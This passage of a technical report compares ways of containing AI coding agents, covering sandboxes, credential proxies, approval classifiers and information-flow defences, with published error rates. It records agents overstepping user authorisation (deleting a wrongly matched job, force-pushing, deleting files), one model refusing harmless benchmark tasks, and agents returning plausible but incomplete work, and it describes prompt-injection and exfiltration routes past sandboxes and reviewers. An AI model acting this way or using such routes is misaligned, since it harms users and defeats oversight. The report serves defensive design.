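A team that starts with the network closed does not have to predict every destination its users will need, because it can expand the allowlist based on actual use. In Claude Code's local sandbox, a command that needs a new domain triggers a prompt, and approval adds the domain to the allowlist. For its own staff, OpenAI sorts destinations into three groups: those Codex may reach, those it may never reach, and unfamiliar ones that need approval. OpenAI also logs how often the sandbox blocks or prompts, and uses those logs to find where the settings need adjusting.

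The agent also has to understand its restrictions. In Cursor's early tests, agents that hit a restriction kept retrying the same command. Engineers changed the results the agent sees to include the restriction it hit and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for more access. Haugland reports that agents then recovered far better and scored significantly higher on Cursor's internal benchmark. A team that plans only for building the sandbox could easily overlook this work on the agent.

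Companies disagree about how long an approval should last. Codex users can approve a type of action for a whole session, and Claude Code remembers an approved domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends asking every time an action would break the isolation rules, and says it is inadequate for one approval to cover many later uses. Asking every time would be safer if users read each prompt, but it could bring back approval fatigue. NVIDIA recommends a narrow allowlist for routine connections to keep such requests rare.

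Access to files can be graded in the same way. In Cowork's no-delete mode, a user who wants receipts sorted can let the agent rename them but not delete them. In Claude Code's sandbox, a developer whose tool has to write outside the project can grant it access to only the folder it needs. Anthropic recommends this over running the tool outside the sandbox, which would be just as quick to set up but would remove every limit on the tool.

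### Fitting the limits to the users and releasing them gradually

An approval prompt protects users only if they can judge the action it would allow. Anthropic therefore advises companies to match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent, and counts both too much friction for experts and too much trust in beginners as failures. A company can serve both groups without building two boundaries. Claude Code's settings let an administrator require the sandbox, block unapproved domains without prompting the user, and keep commands that fail inside the sandbox from running again outside it. A developer working alone can leave those settings off.

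New limits will break some users' work, and a gradual release keeps the number of affected users small while engineers find out what breaks. Cursor first released its sandbox on Macs, to individual subscribers only, while team and enterprise customers kept the old system. It then spent about three months extending the feature to Linux and Windows. By February 2026, a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox, so most still ran outside it even where it was available. Zed turned its sandbox on for everyone by default in version 1.14.

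Adkins and colleagues recommend introducing any strict new control in stages. The security team tries it first, then other teams can opt in, and later it becomes mandatory. For example, a company that wants employees to justify access to sensitive data can start by accepting any justification and explaining what was wrong with the bad ones. It starts locking people out only once most justifications pass. A closely audited emergency override reassures teams that the control won't stop them in a crisis.

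Exceptions can also be handled without a queue. Google restricts which programs can run on employees' computers, but employees can request new ones through a portal called Upvote, which approves some software automatically and lets a set number of colleagues approve the rest. People have used it to approve video games, but it has reportedly still been very effective at keeping out malware. An agent company could handle requests for new allowlist entries in a similar way, although colleagues may find it harder to judge a web domain than a familiar program.

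### An order for adding controls

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, divided its advice into three mandatory controls and six recommended ones. NVIDIA presents these as priorities and leaves the schedule to each organisation, but a team working in steps could release the mandatory controls first.

| Priority | Control | What it mainly prevents |
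|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | Block network access except to known-good destinations | Data theft and remote control by an attacker |
| Mandatory | Block writing outside the project folder | Planting files that run later, outside the sandbox |
| Mandatory | Block writing to configuration files anywhere | Changing the agent's own rules or startup commands |
| Recommended | Block reading outside the project folder | Exposure of private files |
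| Recommended | Sandbox the whole code editor and everything it starts | Escape through helper programs |
| Recommended | Use a virtual machine or similar isolation | Attacks on the core of the operating system |
| Recommended | Ask for approval each time an action would break isolation | Reuse of an old approval by an attacker |
| Recommended | Supply secrets without showing them to the agent | Theft of credentials |
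| Recommended | Clear out or replace sandboxes regularly | Build-up of code and secrets |

The least obvious of the mandatory rules covers configuration files. NVIDIA says that only the user should be able to edit them, by hand, and that the agent should not even be able to ask for permission. Coding agents read these files in the project, and the files can contain standing instructions or commands to run at certain moments. Those commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit the files can get around the other limits. If someone shares the altered project, the change can affect everyone who copies it.

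Some controls are of little use alone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, the agent can send out private files, and without file limits, it can tamper with the system to regain network access. A team that ships one limit a quarter before the other has little protection in the meantime, so the first step needs to include both.

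The best order for adding containment measures also depends on the product. NVIDIA lists virtual machines and the protection of secrets as recommended, while Anthropic included both from the start in Cowork, a product for office workers.

### Letting a contained agent push code

Suppose the developer at the online shop gives the tax fix to Claude Code on the web, which runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. The agent can correct the code there, but the shop keeps its code on GitHub, so someone has to push the fix (send the new commits to GitHub). GitHub accepts a push only with a valid credential.

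The quickest way to build this feature would be to copy the developer's GitHub token, a kind of password for programs, into the virtual machine. Any command the agent ran could then read the token, and a thief could use it on every repository it covers. (A repository is a project's stored code and history.) The strictest choice would be to forbid pushing, so that the developer had to fetch the changes and send them by hand. Anthropic put a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the virtual machine and GitHub. The push now happens in these steps:

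1. The session starts with a fresh copy of the shop's code and a limited credential that Anthropic created for use with the proxy. The real token stays outside.
2. The agent commits the fix and runs Git's ordinary push command, which sends the request and the limited credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy checks the credential and the content of the request, including its destination. It allows a push only to the branch that the session is working on.
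4. If the checks pass, the proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.
5. The developer reviews the branch and decides whether to merge it.

If the hidden instructions in the tax library led the agent to push straight to the shop's main branch, the proxy would block the push. If they led it to steal the credential, the attacker would get one that doesn't work on GitHub. The agent could still put bad code on its own branch, so the developer still needs to review that code.

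Anthropic has since built on this arrangement with auto-fix, a feature described in *Use Claude Code on the web*. Claude watches a pull request and responds when an automatic test fails or a reviewer leaves a comment. If the fix is clear, Claude makes and pushes it. The feature runs in a cloud session, so it can use the existing virtual machine, network rules and proxy. Anthropic's engineers still had to get events from GitHub, decide when Claude should ask before acting, and label the replies it posts under the user's name.

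Reusing the boundary made auto-fix easier to contain, but someone still had to consider what was new in the feature, including a risk that the proxy does not address. Some repositories run a command, such as one that updates a company's servers, whenever someone posts a particular comment, and a reply from Claude could trigger it. Anthropic advises users to check for such automation first and to consider leaving auto-fix off where it exists.

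The same technique works for other services. Users on Anthropic's individual paid plans can store keys that the system attaches to a request only after it leaves the sandbox, but Team and Enterprise customers can't do this yet. A shared component saves work only on the features it was designed to cover. The push feature, for example, works only with GitHub. A user can upload code from GitLab or Bitbucket, but the session can't push the results back.

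NVIDIA leaves more of the job to the user and the agent. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, an agent looks up why the sandbox blocked it and drafts a new network policy that allows pushes to one repository. A person checks the draft before applying it, and the sandbox can load the new policy without restarting. This makes configuration much less tedious, but the agent proposes its own permissions, so the approach suits a user who can read a policy file and notice if it grants too much.

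### Gaps between the steps

A boundary built in steps is incomplete until the last one, and an attacker needs only one gap. How serious this is depends mostly on whether access or containment comes first. If a company opens each kind of access only when its boundary can cover it, as Anthropic did with pushing code from the cloud, users wait longer for the feature but are less exposed. Claude Code on users' own computers, Cursor and Codex for Windows all offered access first and added a sandbox later. Until then, users had to rely on permission prompts or accept the risk. The case for adding containment in steps is much stronger when containment comes first, although offering access first lets a company launch soonest.

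A strict boundary can have gaps even when it is built first. Cowork launched inside a virtual machine with a short list of approved network destinations, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needed to work. An outside party then showed Anthropic that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's other files through that service to an attacker's account. The network filter let the data leave because the destination was on the list.

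Anthropic concluded that each entry on its allowlist, which it had treated as a list of safe places, grants the agent every function available at that destination, including functions nobody had in mind when adding it. Its engineers fixed the problem by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's own token. The proxy had to be inside because Anthropic's servers could not tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. Anthropic added this further step when the product was already shipping, and it introduced one more custom component that could fail.

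This lesson means that opening access on request takes more work than it first appears. Adding a domain takes one line of text, but checking everything an agent could do there may take hours, and the service can add functions later. The default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions includes Amazon's and Google's general-purpose cloud platforms, where anyone can open an account. Anthropic also passes this traffic through a proxy that filters content, and users can choose a shorter list. By the company's own reasoning, the default still grants a great deal of access. A shorter list would be safer but would interrupt more people's work.

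Asking users to approve access to a folder can create a security gap. Zed describes an attack that exploits the moment after the user approves a folder and before the sandboxed command starts. The attacker replaces the folder with a link to a more sensitive one, and the sandbox opens that instead. The window lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command. Zed also acknowledges that its sandbox covers only the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools. An agent could use the editing tool to plant code that runs when the user next builds the project outside the sandbox.

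Some of the convenience of incremental containment comes from the exceptions it allows. If Claude Code's local sandbox can't start, for instance because a required program is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, but then some developers won't be able to start Claude Code until they repair their setup, and others will have tools that stop working with it.

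## The case for checking each action automatically

When a sandbox blocks something a task needs, someone has to decide whether to make an exception. The argument for automated approval is that a reviewing model can make these decisions for the user, and that it prevents most of the harm a strict boundary would prevent while holding up less work, because it can assess a new kind of action before anyone has configured the sandbox to allow it. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a "middle path" between approving every action and skipping the checks. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex a month later.

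### What the reviewing model sees and blocks

Much of what Claude does in auto mode never reaches the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, where version control makes changes easy to inspect. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere go to the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code also suspends user rules that would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier, such as a rule that allows every Python command.

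According to Anthropic, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Leaving out the explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps instructions hidden in a file or web page from reaching it. When Anthropic added the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The classifier caught the most when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like a prompt injection.

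In the tax example, the command sends the developer's passwords to a server the developer never mentioned. That is reason enough for the classifier to block it, even though the classifier would never receive the line that the attacker hid in the library's instructions file.

At launch, the classifier had more than twenty default rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. Many decisions depend on whether the user authorised the action, and the classifier interprets requests narrowly. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the job could have belonged to someone else.

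The list of rules has since grown. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and later documentation list five releases that added blocked categories. One new rule stops Claude from posting a comment that would trigger automation, a risk that users of auto-fix otherwise have to check for themselves. Others cover browser actions that could send data to another site. New tools can also let actions bypass the review. According to Anthropic, until one release, a user's rule allowing a tool called Monitor let the shell commands Monitor ran skip the classifier. So new capabilities still create security work under automated approval. Writing a rule in plain language is probably quicker than building a network opening, but how much quicker is unclear.

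### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Nobody can answer a prompt in an unattended run, so in the March design, reaching either limit ended the run. Anthropic has since changed this so that the blocked action fails but Claude keeps working. This prevents a few wrong blocks from ending an overnight job, but it also removes a point at which a persistent agent had to stop.

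Users can approve a blocked action in conversation too, but they have to name what makes it dangerous. Telling Claude that it can force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. The classifier applies limits that users state, such as "don't push", but it reads them from the conversation each time, so a limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

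### The early error rates

Anthropic published the first accuracy figures for its classifier on March 25, 2026. The classifier's first stage gives a fast yes or no and leans towards blocking. Any action it flags goes to a second stage, which reasons about it before deciding.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
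| Data theft missed (1,000 generated attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With both stages, auto mode wrongly blocks about one harmless action in 250, and these mistakes do little harm because Claude usually finds another way. The 17% miss rate is more serious, but it is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases at Anthropic in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

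In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Someone who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The company calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, and arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

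Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 17% figure still applies to an agent's own overeager actions, because this test covered only deliberate attacks.

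### Testing auto mode against people

Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how much a person would have missed. Anthropic published a controlled study of this question in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed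 flat.

The drop from 17% to 5% is good evidence of approval fatigue. The gap between 13.6% and 89% may be smaller in ordinary work, because the testers had no code or data of their own to lose, and a developer protecting a live database would presumably read more carefully. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to catch than the ambiguous cases it missed in March. A bigger limitation is that the study compared two ways of approving actions and had no group working in a sandbox, so it can't show how automated approval compares with containment.

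Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people approve permission prompts without much thought. Users approved 97% of them, compared with 93% in the earlier figure, but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Users' settings are more worrying. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Without auto mode, many of these people would realistically have had no review at all.

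Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If enough users do the same, that could explain the difference even if auto mode prevented no harm.

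Anthropic commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average with permission checks off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it ran or commissioned all of these tests. From August 14, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but Enterprise customers had to opt in at first. By November, Anthropic had made it the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law.

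### What the pull-request figure shows

The 25% gain in pull requests also comes from the August announcement, which doesn't include how Anthropic matched adopters with other users. Adopters were busier to begin with, and they may also have had more of the long, well-defined tasks that suit an unattended agent. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about an agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A team without such tasks would probably gain less. A comparison of the weeks before and after August 14 would be more convincing, because many people got auto mode on that date without choosing it.

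Vorwerck also reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Like the pull-request figure, this figure concerns user output.

Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at Nuro had started building his own version as a side project, in which a small model approved routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a basic reviewer takes little time to build. Anthropic's months of testing and added rules suggest that making one accurate takes longer.

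### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

Codex uses its reviewer more narrowly. The agent works inside a sandbox, and according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer mainly considers requests to go outside it, for example to reach a blocked website or edit a file elsewhere. Actions the sandbox already allows go ahead without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Users were therefore interrupted 3 times instead of 720, which OpenAI describes as a roughly 200-fold reduction.

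On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The second figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes deletion and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses not very serious. These figures don't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from real incidents.

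OpenAI's reviewer normally sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, while Anthropic withholds both from its reviewer. This gives OpenAI's reviewer more context, but it can also expose it to instructions hidden in those results. OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

The Trajectory Labs test is more informative about Codex than about Claude. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so some of the improvement may come from the sandbox. A competitor paid for the test, and OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

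Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, most often when Codex ran with full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The reports don't show which of the two protections would have prevented the deletions.

### Harm hidden inside an ordinary command

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an independent test, found a much smaller benefit from auto mode. It gave agents 682 tasks in which carrying out a normal development request could cause harm. With auto mode, 14.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval. Both the agent and the classifier used models from other companies, so the result tests auto mode's design and not the product that customers use. The runs without approval also used different agent software, which makes the comparison less exact.

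The same researchers then tried 102 tasks that hid the harm inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run. With auto mode, 62.7% ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approval. A reviewer that reads only the command to clean up and rebuild a project can't tell whether the project's build file deletes temporary files or the source code.

The attacker could exploit the same weakness through the tax library. If the attacker put code that steals passwords in the library's installation script, the command would look like an ordinary installation of a library that the project already lists, which the classifier's rules allow by default. A sandbox with an allowlist would let the installation run but stop the passwords from reaching the attacker's server.

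To address this, Wu and colleagues built a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, shows the reviewing model what changed, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second. The sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who knew about it and could, for example, delay the harm until after the check. Caper also relies on containment because it can't undo a message that has already left the machine, so a company would need the sandbox before it could use Caper.

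### When the harmful request comes from the user

Defenders of containment also object to how the classifier uses the user's intent. It checks whether an action fits the user's request, so if an attacker tricks the user into requesting something harmful, the action fits and nothing looks unusual. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a harmful request that reached Claude through a deceived employee succeeded in 24 of 25 tries. Auto mode had not yet launched, so this result doesn't measure its error rate, but *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every call its researchers presented through the user's input. Egress control would block an upload to an unlisted server no matter who requested it.

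By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. It includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The rule addresses part of the objection, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs in the category. A network rule only compares an address with a list of allowed addresses, although data can still leave through one of them.

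### A reviewer inside a sandbox

Anthropic accepts much of this, describing auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". OpenAI likewise says its reviewer should complement good sandbox design.

Anthropic's advice to customers has been less consistent. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* reported in March that the company still recommended sandboxed environments. By September, Anthropic was telling users that they could work hands-off in auto mode without isolation, though a sandbox or container would add protection. Users had to turn on Claude Code's local sandbox separately, so many who accepted the default were probably protected only by the reviewer.

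If a product needs both, automated approval doesn't spare the company the work of building a boundary, but it can make the boundary much easier to use. When the tax library needs its table of rates from a second site, Claude can name that site in current versions of Claude Code when it proposes the command, and the classifier reviews the command and the site together. If the classifier approves, Claude Code opens the sandbox to that site for that command only, and nobody has to update the allowlist. The drawback is that a model now grants the exceptions, so a wrong approval opens a gap in the boundary.

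A well-designed boundary also reduces the number of actions the reviewer has to check. OpenAI advises customers who see too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox first, instead of configuring the reviewer to approve them. This saves money and time, since each check uses computing power and adds a short delay. Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for the checks in August, so it now bears a cost that grows with use. Customers may also have to update their governance documents. InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* quotes a director at the games company Playtika who said that most of these documents still name a human as the approver.

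The earlier arithmetic model can roughly estimate how both protections together could affect shipping speed. Suppose containment takes half a day per feature, writing and testing the reviewer's rules takes another two hours, and the reviewer lowers the chance of a serious incident in a quarter from 5% to 4%. Leaving aside the time to build either one, the team ships about 28.5 features a quarter with both, 28.8 with containment alone and 28 with neither. On these invented numbers, adding the reviewer means the company ships about one fewer feature a year, but its customers' agents stop far less often.

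## Whether a contained agent gets less done for its users

How much an agent gets done for its users depends on how often it waits for a person and how often it completes the task. A sandbox can save a developer dozens of approval clicks but block a download the agent needs to test its fix, so the developer gets a worse result with less effort. Companies that sell agents have mainly published figures on waiting. Most evidence on completion comes from researchers, who usually test stricter defences than the products use.

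### How many interruptions a sandbox removes

Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts when it released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. In February 2026, Haugland reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. Suppose an agent without a sandbox interrupts its user 50 times during a long task. An 84% cut leaves 8 interruptions, and a 40% cut leaves 30. If the user takes two minutes to notice and answer each one, the agent waits 100 minutes without a sandbox, 16 minutes at Anthropic's rate and 60 minutes at Cursor's.

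Anthropic and Cursor counted different things from different starting points, so their results don't show that Anthropic's sandbox is better. Anthropic counted permission prompts among its own staff, and without the sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission before nearly every command. Cursor counted stops, and its users already had an allowlist of commands that ran without asking. The allowlist had presumably already prevented many of the interruptions that a sandbox would otherwise have removed.

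Neither figure comes from an experiment, as far as the companies' descriptions show. Most requests ran outside Cursor's sandbox at the time. If developers used the sandbox for routine work and turned it off for anything that needed the internet, sandboxed agents would have stopped less often even if the sandbox had no effect. The 25% gain in pull requests among auto mode users has the same weakness.

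The number of approval prompts also falls when a product allows agents to do more. Cursor, for example, lets users allow sandboxed agents to access the network or write to Git without further approval. Each of these settings removes some interruptions but also some protection.

### How Cursor made its sandbox usable

Many commands need unexpected permissions, even for an ordinary build or test, so a crude sandbox would have broken the agent's work. Cursor's engineers had to avoid this on three operating systems. On Macs, they chose Seatbelt over Apple's App Sandbox partly for security. App Sandbox relies on Cursor signing each program, so programs that the agent wrote or altered could have inherited the trusted status that Macs give Cursor.

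On Linux, the difficulty was supporting a Cursor feature that lets users list files the agent must not see. No open-source sandbox supported the list, so the engineers built their own from seccomp and Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts access to files. Their sandbox has to find every listed file and cover it with an unreadable copy, which is the slowest part of the Linux version. A Mac can instead check each file when a command tries to open it. On Windows, most available isolation tools suited browsers rather than developer tools, so Cursor reused its Linux sandbox.

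Engineers then rewrote the description of the agent's command tool to explain what access commands had to files, Git and the network inside the sandbox, and how to ask for more. They ran a few common tasks by hand, noted where the agent went wrong, changed the wording and ran the tasks again. Then they compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor Bench, the company's internal benchmark. The comparison showed the sandboxed agent repeatedly retrying blocked commands, which Cursor reduced by telling the agent which restriction it had hit. Haugland gives no scores for the improvement that followed, so it is unclear whether the sandboxed agent caught up with the unsandboxed one.

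At first some models did not support the sandbox, so Cursor used the old allowlist for them. Feedback from staff and customers during the gradual release persuaded Cursor that the sandbox was not making the product worse, but the company published no measure of how much work those users completed. Cursor now hopes to train agents on the limits of their environment, so that the agents need less explanation of them.

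### Losses that do not look like failures

Cursor also sells cloud agents, each running in its own virtual machine. Ma writes in *What we've learned building cloud agents* that the quality of the agents' work depends most on whether they have the full environment a human developer would have. An agent on a laptop uses its owner's working setup. In the cloud, Cursor has to rebuild that setup, and when something is missing, the agent's work often gets slightly worse without a crash or error message, and people may blame the model.

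In the tax example, an agent that cannot reach the site with the table of rates may be unable to run the tests. It could still edit the calculation and return a plausible pull request, and the developer might not discover the mistake until the shop charged the wrong tax again. Judged by the number of permission prompts, this session would count as a success.

Containment is only one possible cause, since missing software has much the same effect as a blocked website and Ma does not separate the two. But Cursor wants its agents to report blocked network access and missing secrets, so it evidently sees both as obstacles. For instance, keeping credentials outside the sandbox protects them, but a test that needs a key will fail unless something outside supplies it.

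According to Ma, the environment matters more as models improve, because older models could not make much use of a complete environment. A developer at a laptop can see that an agent has stopped to ask for permission, but a blocked cloud agent may sit for hours before anyone checks, so Cursor instructs its cloud agents to act more independently. More than 40% of the company's own pull requests now come from these agents, so working in a virtual machine doesn't prevent an agent from doing a lot of useful work.

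### Starting and running the isolated environment

Isolation takes time and memory too, but the companies have published few measurements. Haugland gives no figures for the delay and memory use that ruled out virtual machines on a Mac. Anthropic says its local sandbox avoids the overhead of starting and managing a container, but it gives no figures either. Stripe's agents run on machines that take 10 seconds to start, and the company seems content with that delay.

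One likely reason for the difference is how often the delay occurs. A ten-second delay hardly matters at the start of a two-hour session, but it would add 33 minutes if each of 200 commands needed a fresh machine. Cloud services can also hide some of the delay. Cursor starts some machines in advance, and it can put a machine to sleep between a user's messages and wake it again. This is harder on a laptop, because an isolated agent competes for memory and disk space with everything else the laptop's owner is running.

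Remote machines can fail in ways a laptop does not. Ma says the early version of Cursor's cloud agents was often only about 90% reliable, partly because a job could be lost when the machine running it went down. Moving to software designed for long-running jobs raised reliability above 99%. The problem came from running agents remotely, not from limiting what they could reach, but a company that isolates agents this way still has to solve it.

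### What stricter defences do to task completion

Researchers measure how much work containment prevents by giving an agent the same tasks with and without containment and counting how many it completes. They have mostly tested structural defences against prompt injection. These defences are rules, enforced outside the model, that govern what untrusted data may influence. They can go further than a sandbox by limiting what the agent does after it reads something an attacker could have written. Many of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in simulated applications.

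Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a structural defence from Microsoft. It labels the data an agent handles as trusted or untrusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and, if one of them requests a meeting, to put the meeting in the calendar. FIDES can handle the request like this:

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES marks their text as untrusted, stores it out of the main model's sight and shows the model only placeholders.
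2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting. The quarantined model can read the emails but has no tools, and it may answer only yes or no.
3. The main model looks at the answer. One word gives an attacker almost no room to insert an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants. FIDES stores these behind another placeholder.
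5. The main model asks to create the event, using the placeholder. FIDES checks the labels against its policy, fills in the details and makes the calendar entry.

If one of the emails contained an instruction to forward the whole inbox, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model cannot send anything. An ordinary agent would read the emails directly, and the same policy would then stop it from creating the event, because untrusted text might have influenced its decision.

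Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They left out the yes-or-no restriction because most of the tasks did not need it.

| Type of task | Completed with no defence | Completed with FIDES | Tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
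| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four types, completion fell from 84% to 50%. The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more than a basic agent, but that is a basic agent under the same security policy, where it completes only 42%. Both comparisons are fair. Adopting FIDES would greatly reduce task completion at a company with no protection, but increase it at one that had already decided to enforce such a policy.

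CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, commits the agent to a plan even earlier. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole task as a short program before the agent reads any data. The data can affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models, in systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialist agents. One benchmark, AssetOpsBench, covers industrial maintenance, such as finding which sensors on a cooling machine could reveal an overheating compressor. The other, MultiAgentDojo, divides AgentDojo's tasks among several agents.

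| Model | AssetOpsBench, no defence | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no defence | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 often refused harmless MultiAgentDojo tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles an attack. Its results on that benchmark therefore cover only the 45 tasks without refusals. Most of the figures have a margin of error of 6 to 10 points.

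Most of the failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes it became clear that an extra step was needed only after a tool returned its result, and an ordinary agent would have taken that step. In other cases a specialist agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead. The lead agent's program did not check for this and carried on with the wrong data. As with Cursor's cloud agents, the user could receive an answer that looked complete.

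These results may understate how much CaMeL lowers performance when used in full, because Peters-Gill and colleagues turned off its optional rules about where data may go. They also had to describe in advance what every tool returns, since the planning model writes code to handle results it has not yet seen. Closing a security gap between the agents lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3 points on average, and by less than 1 point for the two strongest models.

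### Defences that adapt during the task

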